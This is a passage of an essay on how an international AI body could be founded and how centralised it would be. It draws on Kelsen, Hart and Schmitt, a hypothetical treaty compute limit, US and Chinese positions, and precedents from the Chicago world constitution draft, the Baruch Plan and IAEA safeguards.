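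Kelsen treated centralisation as a matter of degree. A unitary state is at the centralised end of his scale, followed by a state with self-governing provinces, a federal state, a confederation and, at the decentralised end, the general international community. The typical differences between a federal state and a confederation are all differences in the degree of centralisation. A federal parliament makes many rules by majority vote, while a confederation's council makes few and often needs every government's consent. Federal officials carry out federal law, while a confederation relies on its members' officials to carry out its rules.

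Federal law commands individuals, while a confederation's rules command states, and this is the hardest difference to fit on a scale. Kelsen's answer rests on his view that a state is the legal order itself, spoken of as if it were a person. A command to "the state" is therefore always a command to some people in it, and the state's own law determines which people. When an AI treaty tells a member to close a data centre, that member's law decides whether a minister, a judge or a regulator must sign the order. In a federal state, the central law would itself name the official. Both are ways of getting a person to act, but the federal one leaves less for the members to decide.

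Kelsen's view that governments can found a federal state by treaty fits this scale. He expressed it in his comments on a draft world constitution that a committee in Chicago published in 1948. Rosenboim quotes his advice to list the governments that would become "contracting parties to the agreement as the original members of the World Federal State". Contracting parties are states that have joined a treaty. Kelsen's own country, Austria, had instead become a federation when a centralised state gave powers to its provinces, without any pact among sovereign states. On Kelsen's scale, neither origin determines how much the centre can do.

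If this is correct, we cannot be certain how centralised an AI body is just from knowing that it rests on a treaty. History gives this inference a good deal of support. The Swiss jurist Luzius Wildhaber (1971) agreed that federal states may begin with a constitution or a treaty, and he found that confederations had held powers people associate with states. The Zollverein, the German customs union of the nineteenth century, could act directly on individuals. The Swiss Federal Pact of 1815 allowed taxes, and the German Confederation of 1820 could restrict its members' autonomy. Wildhaber ended up with "a variety of flexible criteria" rather than a single test. Bosnia and Herzegovina, a later example, has a weak central government even though its founding document is a constitution in both name and function. That constitution is an annex to a treaty, the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, and it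 leaves most powers to the country's two main entities.

But the inference shows only what governments can do. In practice, legal form still matters when the text doesn't address a question, because a treaty is then governed by the Vienna Convention's default rules, while under a national constitution a new statute on data centres ordinarily binds every company in the country. Kelsen's claim is also partly true by definition, because he called any sufficiently centralised legal order a state. A treaty that set up strong enough organs would therefore create a state whatever its drafters intended, and Kelsen never specified how much centralisation this would take.

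### Courts before parliaments

Kelsen wanted to go further than a strong treaty if possible. In *Peace through Law* he described a world federal state as the ideal solution to the problem of war, but one that faced "insurmountable difficulties", at least at the time. One difficulty was that a world parliament with seats in proportion to population would have given India and China several times as many members as the United States and Britain, and he did not expect the two Western powers to accept that. Rosenboim notes that Kelsen never described in much detail what sort of state this would be.

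Kelsen also argued that peace did not have to wait for a world state. He proposed an international court with compulsory jurisdiction, meaning that a state would have to answer any claim against it under international law, even if it had not agreed to that particular case. He wrote that such a court stood on "more solid ground than the dream of a world state". He expected governments to accept a court more readily than a parliament that could outvote them on new rules, because a court applies rules they have already agreed to.

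Kelsen supported this order of steps with history. Within nations, he argued, courts came long before legislatures. Early judges applied custom, and at first they only declared who was in the right and left the winner to enforce the judgment. Central enforcement followed, and deliberate lawmaking by parliaments came later still. He thought international law would probably develop in the same order, and that the League of Nations' founders had been wrong to build it around a political Council rather than its court. The draft charter at the back of *Peace through Law* makes the court the main organ and has a council of great powers enforce its decisions. In the book's second part, Kelsen adds that individuals should be held personally responsible for their state's violations. He was willing to begin with only some states and to leave their defence against outsiders to ordinary alliances.

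Later writers disagree about this sequence. An essay on the international relations website E-IR defends it on logical grounds, arguing that somebody has to establish that a breach occurred before the question of enforcement arises. Edwards, in *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order*, is more critical of the history. He calls the belief that international law would repeat the growth of domestic law an "evolutionist assumption" and finds it prominent in Kelsen's work only between 1934 and 1945. Kelsen was arguing for the court in those years, and one can doubt the assumption without giving up the rest of his theory. One reason for doubt is that tribes acquired judges under conditions that may have little in common with relations between nuclear powers.

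The record since 1945 is mixed. The UN's founders gave the central place to the Security Council, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented in some form. About 75 of the UN's 193 members have accepted its jurisdiction in advance, many with exceptions. China has not, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it. Specialised courts have done better. Galindo (2014), in *A paz (ainda) pela jurisdição compulsória*, judges that Kelsen has been both victorious and defeated, because several international courts now have compulsory jurisdiction but the problem of war and peace remains unsolved.

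The World Trade Organization came closest to what Kelsen described. From 1995 no member could block a case against it, and a winner that got no satisfaction could ask for permission to retaliate. In 1999 the organisation's arbitrators allowed the United States to suspend trade concessions worth 191.4 million dollars a year in a dispute with the EU over bananas. A common tribunal judged the dispute, but the winning state enforced the ruling itself, with permission, much as in Kelsen's account of early courts. This compulsory jurisdiction depended on the United States agreeing to the appointment of appeal judges. It later began to block appointments, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear new cases. A losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing it.

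### One compute limit under three regimes

A hypothetical case shows how Kelsen's distinctions would apply to AI. Forty states sign a treaty whose only rule is that no member may allow a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP unless it has licensed the run and notified the others. State A then suspects that a company in State B has used 60,000 H100-type chips for a hundred days without the other members being notified. Under the earlier assumptions about these chips, the run would use about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice the limit, and draw roughly 80 megawatts.

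Suppose first that each state judges the others. A's satellites show a large building in B with a new power line, and A's analysts estimate its power demand. B replies that it uses the chips there to answer questions for paying customers, which the treaty permits. A does not believe this and stops delivering chips to B. B says that A has breached the treaty and cuts off exports of a metal that A's factories need. The other thirty-eight governments have no authoritative account of what happened in the building and no ruling on who broke the treaty.

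In another version of this example, a common inspectorate reports to all members. Its staff count the chips, read the power logs and find that the whole cluster worked on one project for a hundred days. B has to drop its claim about customers. It now argues that 60 per cent of the operations went into failed experiments, which in its reading do not count, so the run itself used only 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A reads the treaty differently, so the two governments still disagree about the law even though they now agree on the facts. A stops its deliveries as before.

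In the last version, a common panel decides and imposes sanctions. It holds that failed experiments count, finds B in breach and orders every member to stop chip deliveries for two years. Customs officers in each member state carry out the order. The panel has no officers of its own to send if the state that makes most of the chips refuses.

In the table, each function scores one point if a common organ performs it, and half a point if the organ orders it but depends on members to carry it out.

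| Function | Each state judges the others | A common inspectorate reports | A common organ decides and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Each state, with its own intelligence: 0 | Inspectorate: 1 | Inspectorate: 1 |
| Making rules | States, by treaty: 0 | States, by treaty: 0 | States, by treaty: 0 |
| Revising rules | States, each for itself: 0 | States, each for itself: 0 | States, each for itself: 0 |
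| Licensing or forbidding projects | Each state at home: 0 | Each state at home: 0 | Each state at home: 0 |
| Deciding that a breach occurred | Each state: 0 | Each state, using the report: 0 | Panel: 1 |
| Enforcing | Injured state: 0 | Injured state: 0 | Panel orders, members act: ½ |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 2½ |

The three regimes are equally centralised in the static sense, since the same limit holds in all forty states. They differ only in dynamic centralisation. Their legal form is also the same, so knowing that the limit is in a treaty is not enough to tell which regime is in force. The totals are a crude measure because they give a count of chips the same weight as a finding of guilt. Kelsen said that importance matters as well as number, but he offered no scale for it. The ranking is reliable here only because each stronger regime includes everything in the weaker one and adds to it.

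The case also shows a problem with putting courts first. The panel can apply only the limit in the treaty, so once that limit is outdated, the panel must clear dangerous projects until the member states agree on a lower one. Kelsen was thinking mainly of rules against aggression, which do not go out of date in two years. An AI body would probably need some common power to revise its rules, and need it much earlier than his sequence suggests.

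### Realist objections

Realists in international relations hold that power and interest explain what states do far better than law. Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential realists, earned his post-doctoral qualification under Kelsen's supervision. According to Rosenboim, he agreed that a world state would be the ideal cure for war but thought that national sovereignty and nationalism stood in the way. In *Politics among Nations* (1948), he objected that self-help leaves enforcement to the balance of strength between victim and lawbreaker, so a great power can punish a small state but has little to fear from one.

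The British historian E. H. Carr had attacked the idea of a strong court in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He argued that the gravest conflicts arise when a state wants to change the law, and that a judge who applies the existing law cannot resolve them. The dispute over chips is of this kind, because China's main complaint is that the arrangement itself is unfair, rather than that the United States breaks an agreed rule when it refuses an export licence.

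Kelsen replied to arguments like Carr's that a court can decide any dispute. If no rule supports the claim, the judges dismiss it. He thought that whether a dispute is "legal" depends on how the parties choose to settle it, not on how much they care about it. This is logically correct, but a state that loses this way still has its grievance and may still have an army. Robert Schuett, an Austrian scholar, defends Kelsen differently, reading him as a political realist who saw law and politics as bound together. E-IR's *Hans Kelsen* collects Schuett's essay and a review by Felix Rösch, who questions whether Schuett has conflated different strands of realism.

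Morgenthau's objection is harder to answer, because Kelsen's draft charter relies on the great powers to enforce the court's judgments, and they seem unlikely to do so against one of themselves. This is the central case for compute, since the United States and China are the most likely subjects of a serious finding. The objection is weaker against shared fact-finding. A government that trusts only its own strength still wants to know how many chips its rival has, and may prefer an inspector's count to a guess from satellite pictures.

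### Hart's objections

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked the definition of law on which Kelsen's theory rests. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that many legal rules set out how to do something, such as make a valid will or pass a statute, and carry no threat of punishment. Kelsen treated such rules as fragments of longer ones that end in a sanction. The full rule would be that if a parliament has properly passed a statute and someone breaks it, an official ought to punish that person. Hart thought this sacrificed too much for uniformity, because people use these rules to do things and not only to avoid punishment. In an AI treaty, the clause that lets a technical committee lower the threshold by a two-thirds vote would be a rule of the type Hart described.

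Hart agreed with Kelsen that international law is law, but he denied that it needs sanctions to qualify. Individuals are roughly equal in strength, so a community can usually punish one of them at little risk, but states are very unequal, and trying to punish a strong one may start a war that harms everyone more than the original wrong did. Organised sanctions might therefore add little to the reasons states already have for keeping the rules, and even without them governments press claims, admit duties and pay compensation. Hart also doubted that international law has anything like Kelsen's basic norm, the presupposed rule from which all the others draw their validity. He saw international law as a set of separate rules that states accept one by one.

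Kelsen could concede much of this and keep his account of centralisation. We can identify who finds facts, who revises a threshold and who decides on a breach without claiming that every rule is backed by a threat. But Hart's criticism does affect how important each function is. If sanctions make a rule law, the inspectorate in the invented case has only given State A better evidence for its reprisal. If Hart is right that governments often comply for other reasons, the inspectorate's report may be enough to make State B stop the run, especially when B's own officials can no longer deny what the chips were doing.

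## Who could authorise an AI body if no sovereign is agreed?

State B's officials might also ask the inspectors who gave them the right to count B's chips. Under a treaty, B's own government gave them that right when it ratified. A constitution is supposed to bind people who never signed it, including companies and later governments, so it seems to need a founder whose authority they all accept. Nobody has that authority over AI. Whether the lack of one rules out a constitution depends on what a founder is and whether a legal order needs one.

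### Austin's commander and Schmitt's people

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin defined law as the command of a sovereign, backed by a threat. The sovereign is a definite person or group whom most of a society habitually obeys, and who habitually obeys nobody else. States have no such common superior, so Austin classed international law as "positive morality", meaning opinions current among nations.

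By Austin's test, only someone whom the governments with the most chips already obey could found an AI body, and the American and Chinese governments obey no one in this sense. A smaller country that buys American processors may follow American export rules, but obedience in one trade is much less than Austin required. Under his test, a world constitution would not be possible until one power had conquered the rest.

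Hart showed that habits of obedience explain less than Austin thought. When a king dies, his heir's first order is law at once, before anyone has formed a habit of obeying her. Her authority to make law comes from a rule of succession that existed before she took power. The same would be true of an AI council whose members change every three years.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, argued in *Constitutional Theory* (1928) that a people's political will founds its constitution. He built on Emmanuel Sieyès, a French priest who argued in 1789 that the nation exists before any constitution and may replace the one it has. Schmitt held that a people exercises constituent power when it decides what kind of political community it will be. In his view, the written articles only work out that decision, and the people can always decide again.

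The West German constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, makes a claim of this sort. In the text reproduced in the Quill Project's *Preamble to the West German Constitution*, the German people in eleven regions enact it "by virtue of its constituent power" and act also for Germans "to whom participation was denied". But West Germany held no referendum. Sixty-five delegates from the regional parliaments drafted the text, the American, British and French military governors approved it, and ten of the eleven regional parliaments ratified it. Bavaria's parliament voted no but accepted that the Basic Law would apply there anyway. The result was one of Europe's most stable constitutions, so a founder's claim can become credible later if courts and voters act as though it were true. But West Germans already thought of themselves as part of one people. Schmitt denied that humanity was a political unit,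 and suspected that any state claiming to speak for humanity was pursuing its own ends.

### Kelsen's basic norm

Kelsen explained legal authority without relying on a founder. Suppose an inspector orders a data centre to hand over its power logs, and the operator asks why the order is valid. A regulation authorises the order, a statute authorises the regulation, and the constitution authorises the statute. Legislators may have adopted that constitution under an earlier one. Eventually the chain reaches a first constitution, which no earlier law authorised.

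Austin would trace the body's authority to a commander, and Schmitt to the will of a people. Kelsen objected that a command or a wish is only a fact, and that no fact by itself shows that anyone ought to obey, since robbers also give commands. Anyone who treats the inspector's order as valid law must therefore also assume that people ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes. Kelsen called this unwritten, unenacted assumption the basic norm.

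Kelsen thought lawyers assume a basic norm only for a legal order that people by and large obey, and that a successful revolution starts a new chain of legal validity. The United States went through such a break. The Articles of Confederation allowed amendments only if every state legislature agreed, but the convention of 1787 wrote a constitution that took effect once conventions in nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. American judges do not trace the Constitution's validity back to the Articles.

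A treaty can be valid without a world sovereign. A duty to register chips is valid because of the treaty, which is valid because custom requires states to keep their agreements. Kelsen grounded custom in the basic norm of international law, that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. Rosenboim traces this approach to Kelsen's 1920 book on sovereignty, which treated international law as the complete legal order and each state's law as a part of it. Sovereignty, if it existed anywhere, belonged to the whole order. On this view, states never had absolute independence, so they did not give it up by accepting a common court.

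Governments do not usually see themselves this way, and Kelsen admitted that lawyers could instead take their own state's constitution as the foundation and treat international law as valid because that constitution recognises it. He considered the choice between the two starting points political. An American judge ruling on an AI treaty will almost certainly start from the US Constitution.

The test of effectiveness also seems to endorse any coup that succeeds. In October 1958 Pakistan's Supreme Court cited Kelsen when it held, in *State v. Dosso*, that President Iskander Mirza's abolition of the constitution had created a new and valid legal order because it had succeeded. The court overruled that decision in 1972 and found that the earlier judges had misused the theory. Kelsen's defenders can reply that calling an order valid describes it without recommending it. That reply works for a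 scholar but is less convincing for a judge, whose acceptance helps the new rulers succeed. If a few governments seized control of the world's chip factories and everybody else eventually went along, lawyers could use Kelsen's theory to describe the resulting regime as law, but not to decide whether to support it.

### Hart's officials

Hart thought it pointless to assume, as Kelsen did, a rule that everyone ought to obey a constitution whose authority officials already accept. He argued instead that the officials of a developed legal system share an observable way of identifying its laws, which he called the rule of recognition. This rule exists because officials follow it. British judges, for example, treat what Parliament enacts as law and regard a colleague who ignores a statute as mistaken.

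Officials can come to treat a body's orders as law without agreeing on who founded it, as national judges did when they gradually began to apply European law against their own statutes. For an AI body, customs officers, regulators and judges in the countries that make and use the chips would have to follow its orders as law even when their own ministry told them otherwise. At present, American and Chinese officials would follow the ministry. No drafting committee can make officials take this view of the body's orders, although a clear text and a good record might encourage it.

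### The Chicago draft

In 1945 a group of American professors tried to write a world constitution in response to the atomic bomb. On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, argued for world government in a radio discussion. According to SNAC's archive guide, *Committee to Frame a World Constitution*, his colleagues Richard McKeon, a philosopher, and Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, a literary scholar, then asked him to support an institute that would write the constitution. Hutchins agreed in September, and the resulting committee met until July 1947. Its members included the Canadian economic historian Harold Innis and Rexford Tugwell, a former adviser to President Roosevelt, but none of them represented a government.

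In *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues (1948) proposed a Federal Republic of the World whose laws would bind individuals as well as states. Voters everywhere would elect one delegate for each million people. The delegates would choose a president and a law-making Council of 99, with seats spread across nine regions. A Grand Tribunal of sixty judges would hear disputes, and a Supreme Court could strike down laws that conflicted with the constitution's basic guarantees. The constitution could be amended without unanimity, by two-thirds votes in the Council, the Tribunal and the delegates' convention.

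The military clauses most resemble current proposals for AI. A Chamber of Guardians would command the federal armed forces. Advised by an Institute of Technology, it would limit the size and technological level of each member's militia, and only the World Government could make weapons beyond those limits. A rule that let only a single international project exceed a FLOP threshold would have the same structure. Another article would let the World Government take over, at a fair price, any business that became a transnational monopoly.

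Kelsen declined to join the committee but commented on the draft before publication. In his remarks, which Rosenboim found in the committee's papers, he first asked who was supposed to be founding the state. The draft relied on an agreement of "the people of the earth", which Kelsen considered legally meaningless. People without a legal organisation are only a multitude. They cannot decide anything until somebody has determined who may vote and how to count the votes, and whoever determines this has already acted in their place. He therefore wanted the founding governments listed by name, and did not expect them to include every state. He had raised the same objection to the preamble of the UN Charter.

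In the published preamble, the people of the earth agree only on aims, such as peace and justice, while "the governments of the nations" establish the constitution. The committee may have changed the wording because of Kelsen's comments. The preamble still names no governments, and under Article 3 sovereignty still resides in "the people of the world".

Kelsen advised dropping the word "sovereignty". He argued that it means supreme authority, which the people do not have even in a democracy, because they act as an organ of the state and under its law. A student of the constitution could tell from its clauses whether it was democratic. He added that one of the world republic's main purposes was to destroy the last remnants of "the ghost called 'sovereignty'".

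Kelsen objected to "justice" for a similar reason, calling it useful for propaganda but impossible to define. The draft also relied on natural law, the idea that some rights exist whether or not a legislature recognises them, and he asked who was competent to interpret nature. Many believers in natural law accept a right to resist an authority that violates natural rights. If the constitution recognised such rights, a group that felt wronged could claim that the constitution itself permitted disobedience. He also thought the draft's principle that earth, water, air and energy are the common property of humanity was empty without rules on who would manage them and how.

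An AI constitution could easily repeat these mistakes. Its drafters might declare that advanced AI belongs to all humanity and must be safe, without settling who decides what "safe" means. If they based the body's authority on humanity's natural right to survive, a government that found the body too lax could cite that right to justify attacking another country's data centre. A rule such as "No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence from the Council" is less inspiring, but everyone can tell what it forbids and who grants permission.

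Kelsen wanted a stronger world government than the committee had designed, on at least some points. He asked for a firmer ban on the threat or use of force between members and a clearer ranking of federal over state powers. He would also have required every member to admit the republic's citizens, whereas the draft only let the federation supervise migration laws. He complained that grand claims about the founder had replaced definite duties.

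Better drafting would not have saved the project. Kelsen advised the committee to list the founding governments, but no government adopted the draft, so there were none to list. The committee published a journal, *Common Cause*, until it dissolved in June 1951. Interest in world federation had faded by then, which Rosenboim attributes to hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Possible founders of an AI body

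All the world's states together would have the best claim in international law to authorise an AI body, and 193 of them already belong to the UN General Assembly. But the Assembly can only recommend action to governments on a matter like this. When the Assembly created its scientific panel and dialogue on AI, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. To authorise the body themselves, the states would each have to ratify its founding document, and any of them could refuse.

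The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control the chip supply. If they agreed to sell only to registered data centres, most buyers would have to register. Some of them already cooperate under the San Francisco Declaration. But they have no right to command anyone else, and their treaty would create no duties for China, which is building its own chips. Taiwan, which has the most important factories, could not sign an ordinary treaty as a state because most governments do not recognise it as one. It might join as a customs territory, which is how it joined the World Trade Organization.

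The Security Council can bind every UN member on peace and security, and it has created a body with power over individuals without requiring new ratifications. In May 1993 it set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia by resolution. The first defendant to stand trial, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to do this. The tribunal's appeal judges ruled in 1995 that it did, though they were ruling on the legality of their own court. The Council could in theory create an AI inspectorate in the same way, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. At the Council's debate of 24 September 2025, Russia's representative also questioned whether AI in general falls within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states hold too many seats, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*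 (2025). The Stimson Center, an American think tank, considers it a weakness that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. India, for example, has no permanent seat.

The world's people would be the most democratic founder, and some campaigners want a global convention to speak for them. Kelsen's objection still applies, since somebody would first have to write the election rules. The Chicago formula would also give today's population of about 8.2 billion some 8,200 delegates, of whom the United States would choose roughly 4 per cent. An American government would be no more willing to accept this than Kelsen expected in 1944.

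AI companies have the chips and staff, and could agree on technical standards without waiting for diplomats. Other private bodies have done this, including ICANN, a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Its decisions take effect largely because network operators around the world use its list. But companies cannot exempt themselves from their home country's law or impose duties on governments. A licensing body founded by developers would also let them judge their own projects and their competitors'. At the September 2025 debate, Yoshua Bengio warned governments not to cede their sovereignty to companies or the models they deploy.

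### What Washington and Beijing accept

The United States has ruled out any authority above itself as the founder of an AI body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in that debate that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) quoted him. The United Nations press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, has "centralized control in global governance", and the machine transcript also has "in". That wording could mean that Kratsios rejected central control but left room for looser kinds of global governance. He removed the doubt in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reported.

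Kratsios gave two kinds of reason. He doubts the danger, and told the Security Council that "so-called existential risk" was an ideological fixation. He also argued in New Delhi, according to the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune (2026), that centralisation in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". People who take the risks seriously can share this second concern, so designers of a world body would need an answer to it even if the US government changed its mind about the risks.

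The US position hardened during 2026. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty" in place of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He meant being able to contribute to future breakthroughs rather than owning the whole supply chain. In September *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press other G20 members not to set up new oversight bodies. Three weeks later Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the Justice Department would watch the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

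These speeches may have a legal effect. A new rule of customary law can bind states that never signed anything, but many lawyers accept an exception for a state that objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. No customary rule on AI inspection appears to be forming. If one did develop, American lawyers could cite many past objections to argue that it does not bind the United States.

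The United States can reject outside authority over its own AI and still want influence over other countries' AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the US government's 2025 order on AI exports aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. Kratsios also offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. A country that accepted would be legally independent but would still need American export licences for its next generation of chips.

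China supports international governance but wants states to control it. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and for companies to obey the laws of the countries where they supply AI. In the same Security Council debate, Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu supported a central role for the UN, called the Council's role indispensable and wanted rules based on "broad consensus". He opposed unilateralism and the overuse of national security to justify technological barriers, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

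Beijing kept this position in 2026, although it founded WAICO alongside the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. Xi had called that summer for more laws, "technological monitoring" and early-warning systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The important question is who would do the monitoring, and none of these statements included an offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres. China also gives up little by supporting the UN, because it can veto Security Council decisions and block any text that requires consensus.

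The two governments disagree about whether a common organisation should exist, but neither has offered to obey one against its will, which rules out a constitution for now. A treaty remains possible, more clearly on the Chinese side than on the American, though Kratsios did speak approvingly of "cooperation of statesmen". Other leaders want more global governance. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of it posed an "enormous risk", and António Guterres has asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. American policy could also change with a new administration or Congress. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

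### Leaving the source of authority open

Kelsen's theory suggests that states need not settle who is sovereign over AI before they cooperate. Governments that join a treaty for different reasons can all treat the same inspection clause as valid. One might join because it thinks humanity has a common interest in safety, another because it believes that only sovereign consent creates law, and a third because it wants to know how many chips its neighbour has.

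The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows that states can agree to inspections without settling who is sovereign. Seven states claimed parts of Antarctica, some of their claims overlapped, and the United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims. Under Article IV, no party gives up its claim or its objection to other claims, and nothing a party does while the treaty is in force strengthens a claim. Article VII lets the main parties send observers to any station at any time. An American observer can therefore inspect a base on land that Argentina, Chile and Britain all claim.

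Antarctica was an easier case because governments had little of immediate military or commercial value there. AI data centres stand on territory whose ownership is usually undisputed, and their contents may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Antarctic Treaty's method would still carry over to AI. States could agree on inspections and add a clause saying that participation implies no view on whether any body has authority over AI independent of its members' consent.

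The United States shows the danger of leaving the source of a constitution's authority unsettled. For seventy years after 1789, Americans disagreed about whether the people of the whole Union had founded their constitution or the states had made a compact that each could leave. Courts, taxes and elections still worked during that time. In December 1860 South Carolina announced that it was leaving, and the disagreement became a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The Union army had already settled the matter by 1869, when the Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* that no state could secede on its own.

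Schmitt wrote that in a federation, the question of whether the union or its members are sovereign stays open, and that it can stay open only while the members are alike enough to avoid a conflict over their existence. The United States and China have much less in common than South Carolina and Massachusetts did. An AI body could probably count their chips for decades without forcing them to say who has the final word. But if it could forbid projects, the question would arise the first time it ordered one country to stop a training run that that country believed the other was about to match.

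## How much control have international bodies been given over nuclear and chemical technology?

Governments had to decide whether an international body should count materials or forbid activities when they considered uranium in 1946 and, later, nerve gas. Since then, they have given such bodies powers ranging from a right to visit declared plants to formal ownership of nuclear fuel. In the five best-known cases, the power ultimately comes from a treaty, even where the UN Security Council gave the orders, but the inspectors' powers varied widely.

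### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, issued a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Its technical advisers, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone could work while governments ran their own uranium plants. The early steps towards a power station and towards a bomb are the same, so inspectors would have had to guess at a government's intentions. The advisers wanted an international authority to do the dangerous work itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary of the plan, the authority would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world and oversee research and production plants. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would then be in breach, whatever its stated purpose.

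The committee kept this monopoly narrow. In its letter, reproduced in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, it assigns the agency only activities that endanger international security and leaves other research as free as possible. The agency would also redraw the line between dangerous and safe work as science advanced, much as an AI body would have to revise a FLOP threshold.

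Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added punishment to it. In his speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he proposed an authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous activities. It would inspect and license the rest. He also demanded "immediate, swift and sure punishment" of violators, in a passage that Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, relayed to his government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. Baruch suggested that the UN could hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Under his proposal, no government could veto its own punishment in the Security Council.

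The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal five days later. The US ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported it as a ban on making and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks. Governments would have had three months after ratification to destroy their stocks, according to a declassified American summary held by ICAAD, a human-rights group. The two powers wanted similar steps in the opposite order. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Washington meant to disarm only in stages, once controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its uranium deposits to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs without any way to check that other countries were keeping their promise.

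The Soviet government also expected to be outvoted. Andrei Vyshinsky, its deputy foreign minister, later called the proposed agency a trust that the United States would dominate through a dependable majority, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. He objected that the agency would act against violators by majority vote, outside the Security Council. The Commission's vote on 30 December 1946 supported the Soviet expectation. Ten of the twelve members approved Baruch's principles, including the ban on vetoes, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, as the New York Herald Tribune reported in a story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Three of the ten, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, had complained privately about American inflexibility, according to Time's *Atomic Age*.

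The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Baruch Plan was never adopted because it still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The clause also mattered less than Baruch thought. Under any voting rule, if a great power had seized the authority's plants on its territory, the others would have had to decide whether to fight. The legal form was no obstacle, since states could have created the authority by treaty. The plan would have given it more power than any nuclear body has had since. But the plan lacked political backing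 from the Soviet Union, the rival whose uranium and physicists it most needed to cover.

### Safeguards by separate agreement

The next attempt required much less of governments. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect in July 1957 and made the Agency responsible for promoting civil nuclear energy and checking that its help did not serve military purposes. A country can join without opening all its plants to inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan are members, but inspectors see only particular facilities there.

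For most countries the duty to accept inspections comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other party must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material. Each state therefore consents separately to the IAEA's statute, the NPT and its own safeguards agreement.

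Safeguards work like an audit. The state gives the Agency a list of its nuclear facilities, their designs and regular accounts of the material inside. Inspectors then weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the books. Between visits, cameras watch the storage areas, and seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA's yardstick for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which it can no longer exclude that somebody has made a bomb. Before the war of June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent:

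440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235, and 265 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's stock of enriched uranium would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

Inspections of declared sites can miss undeclared work. Iraq joined the NPT and passed its inspections at the Tuwaitha research centre throughout the 1980s, while scientists in other buildings on the same site worked on a bomb. The Agency could already request a special inspection when it considered a state's information inadequate. Such an inspection can cover undeclared places, but the state has to agree to the access. If the state refuses, the Agency's Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent, and then find that the Agency cannot verify the state's material. The Agency has hardly ever used special inspections.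 Romania invited one in 1992 to expose experiments by its fallen dictatorship, and North Korea refused one in 1993 and later left the treaty.

After Iraq, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on a site, and swab surfaces for uranium particles. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but accepting one is voluntary.

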